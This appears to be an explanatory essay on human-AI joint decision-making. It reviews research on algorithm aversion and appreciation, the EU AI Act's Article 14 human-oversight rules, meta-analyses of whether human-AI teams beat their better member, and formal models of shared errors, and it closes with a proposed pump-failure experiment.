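Respondents wanted to lead without excluding the machine, and they accepted more than half of the accountability. When the scenario mentioned both outcomes, they claimed more responsibility for profits than for losses. They did the same when the researchers fixed the decision weights in advance. Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making* reports a similar pattern between human partners. Players in pairs took credit for wins more readily than blame for losses, even when each player's contribution was clear.

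About half of the respondents were students, and none of them worked with a real machine. Their answers also don't show what they would want if they knew who was more accurate. A weight of 60% can amount to full control, because whoever holds 60% of a yes-or-no vote always wins. Averaging gives a similar result in the example of the mole, where removal is better above a 1% chance of melanoma. If the doctor's estimate of 3% gets a weight of 60% and the program's estimate of 0.5% gets 40%, the average is 2% and the doctor still operates. The program would need more than 80% of the weight to change the decision.

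In the group's experiment on sequential risky choices, published in 2023, an equal partnership between human and machine did better than either alone. The questionnaire's respondents wanted somewhat more control than an equal partnership would give them, though the best split will depend on the task.

In *Human-AI cooperation makes individuals more risk seeking*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that people took more risk when working with an AI than with another person, and that their sense of responsibility partly explained the difference. After failures, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they assigned responsibility.

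### Aversion and appreciation

The questionnaire's respondents could not see their imaginary machine make mistakes, which matters a good deal according to *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). In the first of the paper's five studies, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted from application data how well business students had done. Some first made 15 predictions and learned the results, some saw a statistical model's predictions and the results, some did both, and some did neither. Each participant then chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own next ten predictions or the model's.

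The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and nearly twice as large when they ranked American states by airline passengers. But people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Of those who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better, and even they were generally less likely to bet on it.

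People lose confidence in a model after seeing its results partly because they expected too much of it. In one study, participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves, but people managed about 2. Losing confidence in the model was reasonable. The mistake was to remain almost as confident in themselves after seeing their own, larger errors. Wounded pride can't be the whole explanation, because participants did the same when choosing between the model and a stranger.

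Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. All of them then received the same advice, 163 pounds, but half believed it came from an algorithm and half believed it came from other people. On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. Someone who first guessed 183 pounds would move to 174 with the algorithm's advice and to 177 with other people's. People showed a similar preference for the algorithm when predicting song rankings and romantic attraction. When 119 researchers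 tried to predict the result for romantic attraction, they expected on average that people would prefer human advice.

The two sets of results are compatible because Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 studies, people who had not seen such mistakes also tended to prefer the model or be roughly indifferent.

People's choice also depends on whose judgment the algorithm would replace. When Logg and colleagues asked people to choose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose an algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Apparent distrust of machines can therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment, as it mostly was in the fact-checking experiment.

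Professionals may be the hardest to persuade. Logg and colleagues gave the same forecasting questions to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. The professionals largely ignored advice, whether it came from people or an algorithm, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This is a concern for institutions that put experts in charge of a machine, although the test covered only three forecasts and the advice for one of them was poor.

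Most of these experiments used simple statistical models or just the word "algorithm". Advice from a language model can differ from human advice in content as well as in label. Tsinghua University describes an experiment in which GPT-4o rated the health risks of 60 common behaviours higher than people did. Someone who trusts such an adviser will become more cautious, which helps only if they were underestimating the risks. Experiments that label identical advice in two ways measure trust, but they can't show whether following a real system would improve the decision.

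### The hope of being exactly right

Unlike these experiments, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) varied how predictable the outcome was, across nine studies with 4,820 participants. In forecasting tasks, people chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As the outcome became less predictable, the algorithm's chance of a perfect forecast fell, as any forecaster's would, and people became more likely to choose their own predictions. According to Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, this happened even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average.

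The proposed explanation is diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each extra unit of error bothers people less than the one before. Going from a perfect forecast to one that is off by 2 feels worse than going from off by 10 to off by 12. People with this attitude will accept a larger average error for a better chance of being almost exactly right. They may therefore prefer a person, who might get lucky, to an algorithm that is always moderately wrong.

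Suppose a shop's sales next month are equally likely to be *k* units above or *k* units below 100. The algorithm predicts 100, so it is always off by *k*. The manager bets on high sales and overestimates by 2 units, predicting 100 + *k* + 2. The manager is off by 2 if sales are high and by 2*k* + 2 if they are low, so the manager's average error is *k* + 2, always 2 units more than the algorithm's. Now suppose people's dissatisfaction is the square root of the error.

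| Uncertainty | Forecaster | Possible errors | Average error | Average dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (*k* = 1) | Algorithm | 1 or 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Low (*k* = 1) | Manager | 2 or 4 | 3 | 1.7 |
| High (*k* = 16) | Algorithm | 16 or 16 | 16 | 4.0 |
| High (*k* = 16) | Manager | 2 or 34 | 18 | 3.6 |

When uncertainty is low, the algorithm has the smaller average error and leaves people less dissatisfied. When uncertainty is high, people prefer the manager, even though the manager's average error is still 2 units larger. Their preference changes because the extra uncertainty makes the algorithm's steady error less attractive than a gamble, not because the manager has gained any insight into next month's sales.

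This preference makes sense when only an exact answer counts, as in a competition to guess the score of a match. It leads to worse results when the harm grows at least in proportion to the error. For example, a shop that orders 34 units too many has a much bigger problem than one that is off by 16.

Designers may be able to satisfy the preference without handing over authority. In the example, an algorithm that predicted 116 would be exactly right half the time and off by 32 otherwise. Its average error would still be 16, but average dissatisfaction would fall to 2.8, lower than the manager's. *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions* (Dietvorst, 2025) reports 16 studies in which people tended to predict the most likely outcome rather than the average, and preferred models built with diminishing sensitivity to error. Whether designers should build such models depends on how much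 harm large errors do.

The explanation doesn't account for all the evidence. In the 2015 studies, people thought the model was more likely than a human to make a perfect prediction, yet many abandoned it after seeing it make mistakes. *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, a representative survey, found no sign of diminishing sensitivity in the errors people would accept from algorithms. But the survey was about how often an algorithm is wrong, whereas Dietvorst and Bharti mainly studied how far a forecast is from the truth, so it is only weak evidence against their explanation.

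In Dietvorst and Bharti's experiments, people turned away from the algorithm even though it remained the better forecaster as uncertainty rose, so machines' weakness on rare and new cases can't explain their choice. People's preference for a human is therefore poor evidence that a human would make fewer mistakes.

An organisation may not need to give people much power over a good algorithm to get them to accept it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people used an imperfect algorithm more readily if they could modify its forecasts, and that the size of the permitted change made little difference. Limiting each adjustment to a few points could make people more willing to use the algorithm while preventing the worst overrides. But it would also prevent the rare large correction needed when someone knows a decisive fact that the algorithm lacks, such as a broken leg, unless people had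 a separate way to report such facts.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law also gives people a role above the machine. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

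- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

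Article 14 covers AI systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as many medical devices. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A European bail algorithm would probably count as high-risk, as would many programs that read mammograms. Aircraft come mainly under separate aviation rules, and the Act does not apply to purely military systems.

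These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published nine days earlier, postponed them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will now apply from December 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The EU AI Act decides which systems need human oversight by what they are for and how much harm they could do. It separately requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, but a provider cannot avoid the oversight requirement in Article 14 by showing that human overrides make the results worse. High stakes alone are no reason to prefer a human, but they are a practical basis for legislation because legislators can usually judge the possible harm before anyone uses a system, whereas measuring how well people oversee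 it requires a trial.

Article 14 also does not require a human to have the final say in every case. A provider could comply with a system that acts by itself while someone watches and can intervene. For many systems, that person would be doing the kind of monitoring that people do badly.

### Can people do the job?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that such policies often fail because people cannot do what they require. Green examined 41 policies and policy documents from around the world, including the 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed human discretion and 7 required "meaningful" human involvement.

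An agency can get around the first kind of rule by having an employee approve whatever the machine proposes. People given discretion have to do more than that, but they often follow bad advice and reject good advice. Green's examples include judges who override bail algorithms, and London police who judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. Under policies that call for meaningful involvement, reviewers should generally have the authority to disagree, an understanding of the algorithm and all the relevant information. Reviewers in criminal courts already have that authority, but their overrides are still unreliable.

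Green thinks this makes the rules harmful as well as ineffective. They reassure the public about an algorithm that an agency perhaps should not use at all. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the decision, even if that employee had no realistic chance of catching the error.

The evidence supports Green's doubts about oversight as a default, but it doesn't show that oversight always fails. Green mentions a child welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists who kept the authority to recall women found more cancers with the AI's help. Green's proposal allows for such cases. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and then obtain approval through a democratic review. This would add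 the performance test that Article 14 lacks, though testing every system would take time and money.

### Accountability, contestability and dignity

Oversight can also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as accountability, which means that someone has to answer for the decision and can face consequences for it. A program can't be punished or feel ashamed. But accountability doesn't require a person to approve each case, because the law can hold the agency that chose the system responsible. Blaming an employee who had ten seconds to review a case and no independent information would give the public a culprit but wouldn't improve later decisions.

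Contestability means that people can challenge a decision about them. To do so, they need to know that a machine was involved, what it relied on and who can change the result. An appeal can also improve accuracy, because the person affected may have information the decision-maker lacks, such as proof that the machine used someone else's criminal record. Green objects that appeals place the burden on people who have already suffered harm and may lack the money or knowledge to appeal. Agencies could reduce that burden by suspending serious decisions until the appeal is over. Contestability is a stronger argument for a human reviewer with real power than for a human who makes every initial decision.

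Dignity is a stronger reason to involve a human from the start. Some philosophers hold that justice requires a person to consider someone's individual circumstances, at least when the decision involves ethical judgment. Green also cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Higher human error rates can't refute this argument, but the extra errors would still harm applicants. If human decisions raised wrongful refusals of a benefit from 5 to 7 in every 100 applications, all 100 applicants would receive individual attention, but two more would wrongly go without the money. Some applicants might accept that risk, while others would prefer the more accurate machine. If a person approves the machine's answer without reading the file, applicants get no individual attention and the decision is no more accurate.

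## Whether teams beat their better member

Sharing a decision with a machine does not reliably improve the decision. Swedish radiologists found more cancers with AI support, but hurricane forecasters who could consult DeepMind's model predicted storm tracks less accurately than the model alone. Pooling many experiments gives a better idea of what usually happens.

### The pooled results

Experiments score performance on different scales, such as the percentage of correct diagnoses or the error in a predicted house price. To combine them, researchers convert each result into a number called Hedges' g:

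g = *J* × (team's average score − comparison's average score) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much scores vary within the groups, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that matters only in small samples. If a team averages 70 points, the AI alone averages 73 and the standard deviation is 10, *g* is about −0.3. Augmentation compares the team with the human alone, and synergy compares it with whichever member did better alone.

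*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Few of the AI systems were generative, so the same researchers later built a pipeline of AI agents that searches for experiments with generative AI, extracts the results and updates the averages. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gives the pipeline's results as of 26 October 2026.

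| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 from 74 papers | 1,955 from 420 papers |
| Augmentation (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effect sizes behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |

Both analyses found that people usually do better with AI than without it, and that the team usually does worse than its better member alone. The intervals for synergy overlap, so these figures don't show that generative AI makes worse teams than older AI. When the researchers left out 8 outlying experiments, the newer figure shrank to −0.20.

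The newer synergy figure comes from only 54 of 451 experiments, because the others never tested the AI alone. An organisation that runs an experiment without testing the AI alone may learn that its staff work better with AI and still not know whether those staff should be making the decision.

Hedges' g shows the direction of an effect better than its practical importance. A loss of 3 points gives a g of −0.3 if the standard deviation is 10 and −0.6 if it is 5, even though the number of mistakes is the same. Results varied widely between experiments, and in both analyses chance explained less than a tenth of that variation, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in any particular clinic or court.

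### What went with better results

Dividing the work between the human and the AI is the most promising approach. In the 2026 update, teams did better on both measures when each handled different parts of a task. This fits the fact-checking experiment, in which selective automation beat the AI alone. But only 3 of the 106 older experiments assigned the parts in advance. Those three had an average synergy of 0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87.

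The 2026 analysis of which factors were associated with better results is exploratory. It compares experiments that differed in many ways at once, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they tested. If ten unrelated factors had no effect, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05. The association between division of labour and synergy had a p-value of 0.031.

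The researchers also checked only small samples of the AI agents' work. They reviewed 30 papers at each stage, and a model from a different company checked another 30. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about which papers to include. It found no wrong numbers, but with only 30 papers checked, almost one paper in ten could still have errors.

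In the 2024 analysis, synergy depended heavily on which member was better alone. It averaged 0.46 when the human was better and −0.54 when the AI was. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

Teams may also do better when people can learn how reliable the AI is. Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues reanalysed the 74 papers from 2024, and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* calls the original verdict overly pessimistic. According to the German article *Max-Planck-Institut*, only 10 of the 74 studies told participants whether their decisions had been right. Teams tended to beat their better member when people received both this feedback and explanations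 from the AI, and clearly fell short when they received only explanations. No study varied feedback within an experiment, so another difference between the studies could explain the result.

### How a person can lower a machine's accuracy

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked online workers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI was a mock-up with its accuracy fixed in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. The AI improved people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have done 4 points better by accepting all its answers.

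The 69% figure seems to come from the group that received the most help. Each worker judged 30 reviews. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, 2 of 5 very short ones and 1 of 5 with more than three exclamation marks. One group saw only the AI's answers and a claim that it was 90% accurate, and did not do significantly better than people without AI. Another group also saw a warning on every review of the last two types, giving the AI's true accuracy on that type.

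When there are only two possible answers, an adviser who is right 20% of the time is as useful as one who is right 80% of the time, because a person can reverse the advice. If workers had reversed the AI's answer on the ten reviews with warnings and accepted it on the other 20, they would have got 19 + 3 + 4 = 26 of the 30 reviews right, or 87%. But the warnings made no significant difference on those ten reviews. The improvement came mainly from workers accepting the AI's answers more often on the other 20.

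The same design worked much better with photographs of birds. People alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Once people were warned that the AI confused two species of woodpecker, they could look at the picture and tell the birds apart. By contrast, a worker who doubts the AI's answer about a hotel review has little else to go on. Each group had only about 25 people, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

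### Errors in common

A team can gain only from cases where one member is right and the other is wrong. Suppose a human and a machine are each right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases.

| How their errors overlap | Both right | Only the human right | Only the machine right | Both wrong | Best possible team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 20 cases | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 15 cases in common | 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 85 |
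| Unrelated errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 96 |
| No cases in common | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

If both members err on the same 20 cases, they never disagree, so teaming up cannot improve their score. The best possible score assumes the team always picks the right member when they disagree. A team that settles disagreements by coin toss scores 80 in every row. If it picks correctly 75% of the time, it scores 88 when errors are unrelated but only 82.5 when the members share 15 errors.

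It is harder for a team to beat its better member when the two differ in accuracy. Suppose the machine is right on 90 of 100 cases and the human on 70, and their errors are unrelated. Only the machine is right on 27 cases, and only the human is right on 7. To beat the machine, the team has to pick the right member in more than 27 of these 34 cases, or about 79%.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into an exact condition. They assume that there are two possible answers and that the team never departs from an answer on which both members agree. The team then beats both members if, and only if:

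- when it follows the human against the AI, it is right more often than wrong
- when it follows the AI against the human, it is right more often than wrong

The proof applies the arithmetic of overriding a formula to both the AI and the human. The team's answer differs from the AI's only when the human and the AI disagree and the team follows the human, so the team beats the AI only if it is right more often than wrong in those cases. Likewise, the team beats the human only if it is right more often than wrong when it follows the AI in a disagreement.

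They also counted these patterns in seven clinical studies, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. In three of the studies, the team did better than both the doctors alone and the AI alone. In one of these three, on growths in the bowel, doctors kept their own answer 1,205 times when the AI disagreed, and were right 954 times. In a study of knee scans where the team did worse than the AI alone, doctors kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed, and were right only 202 times.

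The AI was more accurate than the doctors in all four studies where the team failed. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts suggest that the doctors overrode the AI too readily. In each of those four studies, doctors kept their first answer in more than two-thirds of the disagreements, and they were wrong more often than right when they did. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI, whose mistakes may not resemble those of a real one.

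### When nobody knows how good the AI is

A team that knows from past cases how its members' errors are related can benefit from even a fairly weak AI. Often the team doesn't know this, because the AI or the task is new. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can still be sure of gaining from the AI. Their main model assumes normally distributed errors and measures loss by squared error. The person knows how accurate their own estimates are and how those estimates relate to the AI's, but knows only a lower limit, *δ*, for the covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth, which measures how strongly the two move together.

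If the two members' errors are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, some rule for using the AI is certain to improve on the person alone. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, such a rule exists only when

*γ* < *δ* × *V*

where *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the errors and *V* is the share of the variation in the person's estimates that is error. If *δ* is 0.5 and *V* is 0.2, *γ* must be below 0.1. For a more accurate person with a *V* of 0.04, it must be below 0.02. Good judges can therefore tolerate very little shared error before an unproven AI stops being a safe bet. The theorem guarantees augmentation, and the team could still do worse than the AI alone.

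Byun and Wilder then compared human predictions with those of GPT-5 models. Their errors had a correlation of 0.22 for the results of social science experiments and 0.96 for questions from ForecastBench. The second figure partly reflects chance in the events, because two forecasters who both correctly give an event a 70% chance make identical errors whether or not it happens. The human forecasts in this comparison had a mean squared error of 0.514, about twice that of always answering 50%, so they may not be typical. Asking the model to argue against the obvious answer made the correlation negative for the social science experiments, but no other prompt made it negative on either set of questions.

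### Confidence that tracks accuracy

When two members disagree, the team needs some sign of which is right. Their confidence can provide one if each member is more confident when correct. In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied teams that decide yes-or-no questions using only each member's answer and confidence. They assumed that each member's evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread whichever answer is true.

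Guo and colleagues conclude that no rule can beat the better member once the correlation between errors passes a threshold. For equally accurate members who do little better than guessing, the threshold is roughly their accuracy. This conclusion seems too strong. Averaging two equally good pieces of evidence reduces the error variance unless their errors are perfectly correlated. In the model, a member's confidence reveals how strong the evidence is, so a team could average its members' evidence and always gain a little accuracy.

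Their data do support the weaker claim that pairs gain little when their members make the same errors. They used a formula to combine the answers of 4,000 human–AI pairs on an image-classification task. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2% in accuracy over their better member, while pairs above it gained 0.3%, which could be due to chance. Gains were also larger when one member's confidence predicted its correctness much better than the other's did. The third of pairs with the biggest difference gained 5.8%, and the third with the smallest gained 2.1%. Their measure of confidence also reflects accuracy itself, so this doesn't isolate the value of knowing when one is wrong. People who talk to an AI might do better or worse than the formula.

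### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also lose accuracy by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own when both rely on the same facts, as radiologists did in the chest X-ray experiment. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) calculate the size of this loss in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. They assume that the evidence is normally distributed, that accuracy is measured by squared error, and that the person knows how accurate each source is and errs only in treating the two as independent. The overlap, *λ*, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has.

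Precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. If *p* is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *h* that of the human's evidence and *a* that of the AI's, the expected losses are

human alone: 1 / (*p* + *h*)

AI alone: 1 / (*p* + *a*)

human with AI: 1 / *T* + 2*λa* / *T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

The first term for the human with AI is the loss if the evidence really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap. With *p* and *h* equal to 1 and an overlap of 60%, the losses are:

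| AI's precision (*a*) | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 |

The weak AI makes the person very slightly worse, the middling one produces synergy, and the strong one would do better without the person. If the overlap is below 50%, the person always does better with the AI's help than alone. With these values of *p* and *h*, an overlap above 75% rules out synergy however good the AI is.

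Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with a person who makes this mistake. This depends on the AI getting enough evidence. In their model, the AI can use only the facts accessible to it, so if the person has enough private information, the AI may run out of evidence before it overtakes the team. The model also leaves out other mistakes, such as giving the AI too little weight.

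### What an experiment would have to vary

These results provide little evidence on whether people should lead when uncertainty is high. Neither meta-analysis reports results by how uncertain or novel the cases were. Almost all the older experiments gave the final decision to the human, so they cannot show what happens when authority changes. Most measured average performance, which hides rare but very harmful errors. Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping people involved in bail decisions or radiology may be worthwhile if they prevent such errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

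A better test would vary uncertainty, novelty and authority separately. For example, participants could predict whether simulated pumps will fail, using readings of temperature and vibration. The simulation would control each factor:

- Uncertainty: in one version the readings nearly settle whether a pump fails, and in the other chance plays a much larger part.
- Novelty: most pumps carry water, like those in the training data. A few carry syrup, which changes what the readings mean, and a note tells both the human and the machine so.
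- Authority: the researchers randomly assign people to decide alone, to decide after seeing the machine's answer, to give an estimate to a machine that then decides, or to decide only the cases that a router sends them. The machine would also decide every case alone.

The researchers would set the loss for each kind of error before the test and report expected losses as well as error rates. They should test both an ordinary classifier and a current language model, since the language model's training may have covered syrup. The human and the machine would have the same facts at first, and a later version could give the human information the machine lacks.

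If uncertainty itself is a reason for humans to lead, people should do better relative to the machine when chance plays a larger part, even with ordinary pumps. If the reason is novelty, the improvement should appear with the syrup pumps in both versions, though it might not if people understand syrup no better than the machine does.

Novel cases have to stay rare, or participants will learn to expect them. Each person could judge 50 pumps, with one novel pump at a random point. The researchers would need about 290 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 20% and 30% on the novel pumps. Testing whether a gap of that size depends on the level of chance would take roughly twice as many per group. With four arrangements involving people and two levels of chance, there would be eight groups and about 4,600 participants in total.
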